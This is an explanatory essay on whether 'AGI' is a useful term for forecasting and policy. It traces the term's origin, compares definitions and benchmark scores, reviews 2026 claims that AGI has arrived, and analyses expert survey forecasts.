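# Is "AGI" a useful term for forecasting AI and making policy?

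## What does AGI mean, and what is the term used for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all tasks of some kind. Definitions differ on which kind of task counts, what share of those tasks the AI must be able to do, and which humans it is compared with. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, aim to build AGI. Forecasters estimate the year it will arrive, and some governments refer to it in their AI strategies.

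Researchers disagree about whether the term helps with any of this. Critics say it has no agreed meaning, presents a gradual change as a single threshold and distorts priorities. Defenders say it refers to a real change, the point at which human labour no longer limits what an economy can produce, and that even a vague term can draw attention to something important.

### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Most of the paper concerns factories of self-replicating molecular machines, but Gubrud argued that advanced AI could create similar dangers without them. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that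 would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious. Gubrud cared whether they could replace people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle, because people, more than materials or technology, limit industrial and military output.

The term entered computer science separately. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI "in 2002 or so". Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time.

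Goertzel and Legg wanted to distinguish their aim from narrow AI, meaning systems that do one job. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained that some researchers at the time thought projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its original goal of humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI then, took the new term as "a pejorative" for everyone whose research had a more limited aim. Goertzel himself had reservations about the term, since "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general".

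The meaning has also changed over time. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with opening doors and doing laundry, and according to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. These later definitions largely left out the work in mines and factories that Gubrud had mentioned.

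### How the definitions differ

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, set a stricter standard in an early 2026 interview with Big Technology, requiring "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

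*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, instead treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, which promotes AI tests built on that idea, defines AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans".

| Definition | Which tasks | What share | Which humans | Performance or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Not specified | Performance |
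| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" level | Cognitive tasks | Most | The median adult who has the skill | Performance, including at learning new skills |
| Hassabis | Cognitive capabilities | All | Humans in general, including the most creative | Performance |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | All | A well-educated adult | Performance, including at storing new memories |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Any stated range of tasks | Not specified | Not specified | Learning |

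The difference between "most" and "all" matters because AI abilities are jagged, far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. A system with one severe weakness can meet OpenAI's definition but not Hassabis's. Hendrycks and colleagues also require strength in every domain. They adapt tests of human cognition to score AI systems in ten domains, each worth 10 points, and count a total of 100 as AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. That zero capped its total at 90, so it could not have qualified as AGI by improving only in other domains.

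The choice of which humans to compare a system with can change the standard just as much. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, at the same company, propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system might draft contracts better than half of that sample and still be worse than almost any lawyer. Some standards are much higher. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis is looking for groundbreaking conjectures worthy of a new Einstein, or for a Picasso or a Mozart in the arts. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to outdo "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill.

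Morris and colleagues placed existing definitions of AGI on a scale of performance. Its lowest level for AI, "Emerging", is about equal to an unskilled human. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They put Legg's definition at "Competent" and OpenAI's at "Exceptional". At "Emerging" they put the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. People who use the term "AGI" can therefore mean anything from the level of an unskilled human to that of the top one per cent of skilled adults.

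Chollet disagrees with the others about what to measure, not just how high to set the threshold. He argues that developers can give a system skill at a task by using enough training data, so a high score may reflect the data more than the system's ability to handle something new. ARC Prize calls the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. Both points seem right, and which one matters depends on the purpose. How a system acquired its skill matters little to an employer deciding whether to replace staff, provided the work is good, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the system will handle an unfamiliar problem.

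Even a single company may use AGI to mean different things. On another page, OpenAI describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor economic value.

### What the definitions measure

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether applying them means looking at a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in controlled tests. They find a serious flaw in each approach.

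"Transformative AI" is the clearest example of defining AI by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant to include systems that lack many human abilities, as Jasmine Sun notes in *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of these terms. An AI that could do little except speed up science might be transformative without being AGI.

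Narayanan and Kapoor put OpenAI's charter definition in the same group. They argue that whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends as much on laws, workplaces and other inventions as on the AI. In their example, society will not let AI systems run large experiments on people by themselves, so AI cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher, whatever its abilities. Morris and colleagues would avoid this difficulty by judging a system on its potential, so one that could substitute for labour would qualify even if law or custom kept it out of the workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could establish such potential in advance, because no laboratory can reproduce the complications of real work well enough. OpenAI's wording could refer to either actual or potential performance.

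Definitions based on inner workings concern whether a machine really understands, reasons or has a mind. The best-known example is the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally is a mind. Morris and colleagues reject this approach as impractical because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor set it aside because they care about AI's effects on the world, which could be large well before AI is fully humanlike.

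The most common basis for defining AGI is behaviour in tests, which the schemes of Hendrycks and Burnell both use. A familiar weakness of this approach is that developers can improve a test score without making the system more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues accept a version of this limit, describing their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and not offering the score as a direct predictor of automation. Chollet's definition fits this category less neatly. It is based on learning efficiency, which is a property of how a system works, but he measures it through behaviour, using visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers.

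Definitions based on AGI's effects are closest to what policymakers worry about, but we can't tell whether they have been met until those effects appear, perhaps decades after the technology exists. A test can produce results within days of a model's release, though it may measure something policymakers don't need to know.

### From a definition to a forecasting question

Forecasters face the same trade-off more acutely. A forecasting question asks how likely an event is to happen by a certain date, and its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether it has happened. Good criteria let two people who disagree about everything else reach the same verdict.

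The question "Will AI be able to do most office work by 2030?" doesn't specify how to decide the answer. One person could reasonably judge it by a demonstration and another by employment figures. In contrast, "Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics report fewer than one million customer service representatives for any year up to 2030?" specifies a source, a number and a date, so anyone can look up the answer.

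The second question is an operationalisation, meaning a version of a vague concept precise enough to measure or forecast. But its answer would tell the first person little about what they wanted to know. The number could fall below one million because companies moved the jobs abroad, without AI playing any part. AI could also take over much of the work while firms kept their staff to supervise it.

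Measurable definitions of AGI have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A system could pass the exam and be of little use in most jobs. The term "transformative AI" has the opposite problem. Such AI is important by definition, but people living through a second industrial revolution might argue for decades about whether it was one. They might also disagree about the date, since the definition can refer to the year someone builds the system or the year society changes.

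### Three uses and four tests

How much this imprecision matters depends on what people are doing with the term, and they do at least three things with it.

One use of the term is to forecast when AGI will arrive. An ambiguous definition makes these forecasts hard to compare. If one expert expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2045, they may disagree about the future of AI or only about what "AGI" means.

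Another use of the term is as a trigger in a rule or contract, so that the arrival of AGI changes what somebody must do. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft worked this way, and so does a promise in OpenAI's charter. The company commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise depends on a forecast of AGI, but the charter does not name anyone to make that forecast and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Lawmakers who use AGI as a trigger must also choose a definition. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition is "simply impossible".

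The term also serves as a shared goal, or as shorthand for a certain outlook on AI. Sun calls it "an ambition and an aspiration" and a Schelling point, a focal point that lets people coordinate without settling the details. Sun thinks an all-or-nothing view of AGI is misleading but still expects to keep using the word. OpenAI apparently does too. Altman, its chief executive, keeps AGI in the mission statement in *Our principles* (2026) without defining it. The document uses the term twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has criticized this kind of looseness, describing AGI to Scientific American as little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

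Four tests can separate the useful applications of the term from the others:

- Do the people who use it mean the same thing?
- Can anyone observe its arrival?
- Does something important change at that point?
- Do people make better decisions with the term than they would without it?

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once a bomb exploded, nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the consequences for the war were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of arrival nor immediate consequences. Even if they are right, this would be a bigger problem for some uses of the term than for others. A contract that depends on an event nobody can observe is likely to end in a dispute, and a forecast of a date on which nothing important changes has little value to a planner. A research goal can still be useful despite both problems,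 provided it leads researchers to choose better projects.

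## Can anyone tell whether AGI has arrived?

Since 2023, several prominent people have announced that AGI has arrived. They were talking about different AI systems, and most did not define the term. Other experts think AGI is still a decade or more away.

### How the definitions came apart

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained this disagreement in a 2026 essay. She described AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than a single specific one.

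Toner accepts that people can discuss vague concepts such as love and justice. They could once discuss AGI in the same way. When all AI was narrow, every definition of AGI described something far more capable than existing systems, so it made little difference which one a speaker had in mind.

It also seemed possible that AI would meet all the definitions at roughly the same time. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, a system that could do most paid work would probably also have learned new skills as well as people do. Instead, AI turned out to be much better at some tasks than others, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another. Toner concludes that the best current systems already meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others. In her example, three people discuss AGI and think they mean the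 same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

A single model can be much better at some tasks than at others. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes as closer to real office work. OpenAI found a similar gap between two tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks, on which Astra scored 100 per cent and 42.4 per cent. Because these scores depend partly on how hard each test is, it is more informative to compare Astra with people, very few of whom could solve a FrontierMath problem although millions do office work.

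Astra's apparent abilities also depend on the reliability required. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, the model could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

This evidence supports Toner's account of why the definitions diverged. She also claims that the confusion is starting to damage people's ability to think together about advanced AI, and she would replace the term with names for specific milestones. The claim about damage is harder to check, but the recent announcements of AGI are a reasonable place to look for evidence.

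### Who has announced AGI, and what they meant

| Date | Claim | Definition behind it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig: language models are already AGI | Ability to do many tasks without direct training in them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 is AGI | For some people, simply a system like o3 with tools |
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang: AGI is here now | AI that can start, grow and run a billion-dollar company |
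| August 2026 | Huang: AGI is here "for many tasks" | None |
| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | None |
| 6 September 2026 | Huang: "AGI has arrived" | None |

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, still defends the earliest of these claims. He treats generality and level of ability as separate matters, according to *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026). A pocket calculator, for example, is narrow despite its superhuman ability. He considers the first large language models general, even though they were barely articulate. They learned only to predict the next word of a text, but doing that well for any text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, which lets people ask a model to do an open-ended range of things. By this standard, AGI arrived with the first language models, and later improvements only made it better.

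Toner dates further claims to April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and to December 2025 and February 2026. The o3 model had done well on Chollet's visual puzzles. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports Chollet's estimate that each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. He made his March claim in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI says a lot* (2026), Fridman suggested the billion-dollar company as a test and asked whether AI could pass it within five to 20 years. Huang replied, "I think it's now." In 2023 he used a different standard, software that does reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence, and expected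 AI to meet it within five years. Fridman's test is at least concrete, but the evidence on smaller businesses is discouraging. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

Huang was more careful on an earnings call in August. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* reports that he limited the claim to "many tasks". This qualification removes most of the meaning of "general", since a chess computer also matches humans at some tasks.

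OpenAI's president, Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era at Astra's launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied, in Huxiu's account, that AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for the company's mission. In a separate interview, quoted in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Shortly before the launch, according to Wu, Altman had called AGI an extremely vague term and come close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing. Huxiu reports that three OpenAI executives gave three different answers about how close the company was to AGI.

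Huang's post of 6 September also promoted Nvidia. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and the rest of his post described how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used (The Next Web, 2026). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that investors did not care. Perhaps they did not believe Huang, or perhaps they already knew what Astra could do and learned nothing more from the label.

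### The objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Unlike Toner, Marcus believes that AGI has a reasonably clear meaning and that companies keep changing it to suit themselves. In an earlier essay, *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he defines AGI as intelligence that is flexible, general, and at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. Goertzel and Legg approved this wording in 2023. Marcus objects to economic definitions because a company could automate every job with a separate specialized system without ever building a general one. He finds definitions based on profit even worse because the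 iPhone would have met them long ago.

Marcus's own definition still leaves people to decide what counts as flexible or resourceful. To make it more concrete, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed examples of what an AGI should be able to do, such as follow the plot of a film or novel and cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The most demanding example was to translate mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a symbolic form that software can check. OpenAI says Astra has now done something very similar. The company has disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI credited the proposed proof to a more capable internal model and said that Astra had formalized and verified it, though the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. If OpenAI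 is right, a system can do well on the example Marcus thought hardest without being able to cook.

Forrester, a research firm, says AGI is here but barely competent, and accuses Marcus and other independent critics of raising the standard. Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, the scoring scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues. He later turned to a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester considers several of these tasks closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in most or all ways. The criticism is partly fair. Marcus has kept the same verbal definition since 2023, but he has offered different tests for it, and an outsider would have to use those tests to judge whether AGI has arrived.

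Two other pioneers of AGI research told Musser that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he could not do himself. Because Bach objects to how the systems learn and Goertzel to what they produce, an improvement that satisfied one of them might not satisfy the other.

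Huxiu argues that this disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would be over if AI had really crossed the threshold. That would follow only if everyone placed the threshold at the same point. A system that met even the strictest definition would probably end most of the argument, so the continuing dispute suggests that Astra does not meet that definition. It could still meet several others.

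### One model and many tests

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published its comparison on 10 September 2026. It pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It therefore compared the public evidence about Astra with many of the tests researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's Imitation Game of 1950.

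| Test | What the system has to do | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's memory features | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | The same | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
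| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows | 41.4% |
| Imitation Game | Converse like a human | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot explain | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |

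Someone who cares most about mathematics could conclude from these results that Astra is well beyond most humans, while someone who wants to automate an office would see a score below 50 per cent. Many of the older proposals require abilities that none of these scores measure. In the Coffee Test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, so software cannot take the test without a robot.

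The comparison also raises the question of what counts as one system. OpenAI announced its proposed Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a different model produced the proof, so it may not support their claims. The AGI Society points out that when a company demonstrates abilities across several systems, no one system necessarily has all those abilities.

The same difficulty affects the two scores for ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays simple games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. In the standard set-up, used for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of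 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in the other. The difference was larger when the model reasoned less. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5 per cent in the standard set-up and 98.0 per cent with OpenAI's features.

Either score is a large advance on the two earlier models, which both scored below 1 per cent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted the actions they needed to finish each level. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating humans from AI.

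Which score matters more depends on whether "AI" means a model or a finished product. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard set-up. A business that buys Astra gets the memory features too, and has little reason to care how the model performs without them. ARC Prize does not treat even a score of 99.9 per cent as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the test measures only one part of intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test".

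### An attempt to fix the meaning by measurement

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid such disputes by deciding in advance what to measure. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and each of those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests of these narrower abilities for AI. In one reasoning test, for example, the system has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on its guesses. In a memory test, it has to answer questions about a conversation from the day before.

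The scheme lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so people can apply it with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means two people could give the same model different scores.

| Domain, out of 10 | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
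| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The individual scores are more informative than the total. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for most of the 30-point gain, while speed and the two long-term memory scores did not change. The definition's website lists scores for these two models but not for later ones.

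The total depends on the decision to give every domain the same weight. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 while suffering from a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and objects to adding up the scores at all, because a sum lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He replaces the ordinary average with a more general formula:

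M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, each between 0 and 1, and p controls how far a strong domain can offset a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains count for more. At p = 0 it gives the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (his slightly different figure for the ordinary average) to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent.

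Fourati's stricter figures also depend on a choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces GPT-5's zero for memory with one in a million, which gives a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Using one in a hundred would have given about 39 per cent. The formula also makes progress look very uneven. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 per cent, its total under the original scheme would rise by three points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to more than 50 per cent. Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious weakness, but his formula can't establish how much that weakness matters.

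The zero for memory is disputable because users can make up for much of what a model fails to remember by giving it a long record of earlier work or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. The same disagreement arose over ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's memory features added 37 points to the best score. Even with a precise scoring scheme, someone has to decide which parts of the software belong to the AI.

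### Is AGI clear enough from a distance?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone driving there from far away has a clear destination. Close by, it is hard to say exactly where the Bay Area begins, and two passengers might disagree about whether they have arrived. "The Bay Area" is still a reasonable name for their destination.

Irving's comparison fits Toner's view that the term worked well while AI was far from meeting any definition of it. The comparison is less reassuring about the present, because 50 miles of uncertainty about the boundary matters to a driver 20 miles away, even though a driver 3,000 miles away can ignore it. Agüera y Arcas believes that AI reached AGI several years ago, while people with stricter definitions expect to wait another decade or more, so the uncertainty about the boundary is now about as large as the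 distance left to it.

The comparison also assumes that progress toward one definition is progress toward all the others. A company could get closer to meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter by building separate systems for separate jobs, but this would bring it no closer to AGI as Marcus defines it.

Irving's point is stronger for people looking back. Brockman suggested that people may come to see this period as the time when AGI was created. A historian in 2060 might well date AGI to the 2020s, just as historians date the Industrial Revolution without naming the day it began. But a historian's later dating can't help someone who has to decide in 2026 whether a rule about AGI applies to Astra.

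### Does general intelligence exist?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, has a more basic objection. In a 2025 post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists believed burning materials released until they found a better explanation of fire. Vallor thinks that general intelligence is also an outdated concept that refers to nothing real, and that the separate capabilities researchers now study better explain everything it was supposed to explain. If general intelligence isn't real, nobody can detect the arrival of AGI.

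Research on humans gives the older concept some support. As Fourati notes, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern need not come from a single underlying ability, but it makes "general intelligence" a useful summary of a person. The term is a poorer summary of Astra, whose success in mathematics would be a poor predictor of its performance in an office. But Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many AI abilities improved together as developers used more computing power for training. A model that is better than its predecessor at one task is therefore likely to be better at many, even if its mix of strengths and weaknesses remains very unlike a human's.

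The 4gravitons post accepts much of Vallor's argument about science but defends AGI as a type of product, comparing it to the word processor. Computers still lack some of the many capabilities involved in processing words, since people continue to earn a living as writers. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and word processors changed office work without taking over everything a secretary did in the 1960s. Similarly, AGI could be a technology that handles enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people to do them.

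This answer avoids Vallor's objection, because a machine can cover a bundle of tasks without having a single ability called general intelligence. But it departs from what Marcus and Chollet mean by AGI, and it leaves open how many tasks are enough. Like any definition based on effects, it can also be applied only after a delay. Offices adopted the word processor over years, and nobody could have judged Astra this way in the week of its launch.

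## How much do AGI forecasts depend on the definition?

Recent forecasts for AI that matches or outperforms humans range from the late 2020s to the next century. Some of this range comes from differing definitions, and the rest comes from disagreement about how AI will develop, which better definitions would not remove. Comparing similar people's answers to different questions, and different people's answers to the same question, helps separate these two causes.

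### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their forecasts for two very similar milestones. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, respondents had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

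The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50 per cent for every job until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering the one about tasks and 774 the one about jobs, so a difference between the two groups is very unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

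Earlier surveys had found the same thing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, already put full automation more than a century away. The peer-reviewed version of the later paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives these dates for all three rounds:

| Survey | 50% chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
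|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to predict when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have overlooked physical work until they read about occupations.

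Another possibility is that respondents predicted when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a specialist review of the field, makes this mistake when it explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question's wording excludes deployment. Researchers filling in a survey could probably misread the definition in the same way.

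The gap is smaller in years at the 10 per cent level. The 2023 respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027, and of full automation of occupations by 2037. But asking about occupations instead of tasks made the wait from the survey date about three and a half to four times as long at both levels. It rose from four years to 14 at the 10 per cent level, and from 24 years to 93 at the 50 per cent level.

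Other results suggest that many respondents did not have a settled view. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but 24 years to be able to do every task. (OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, less than three years after the survey.) Answers also depended on the form of the question. Half of the respondents saw a list of years and gave a probability for each, while the other half saw probabilities and gave a year for each. For the same milestone, with the same definition, the first group's 50 per cent date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17.

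To calculate a single date, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. The forecast for every task had moved 13 years earlier in the year before the survey, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon", but the April 2026 review still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts.

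### A more exact milestone

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, used a much more detailed definition. Its panel, which answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events.

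The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and the date at 2050, with a 25 per cent probability by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance at 80 per cent, but gave a date of 2047.

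The experts' even odds of AGI by 2050 assume that the panel will agree on AGI this century, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it will not. Including that chance lowers the probability by 2050 to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall probability reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. This is only an estimate, because it combines medians that may come from different people, but the condition alone seems to make the headline date about seven years earlier.

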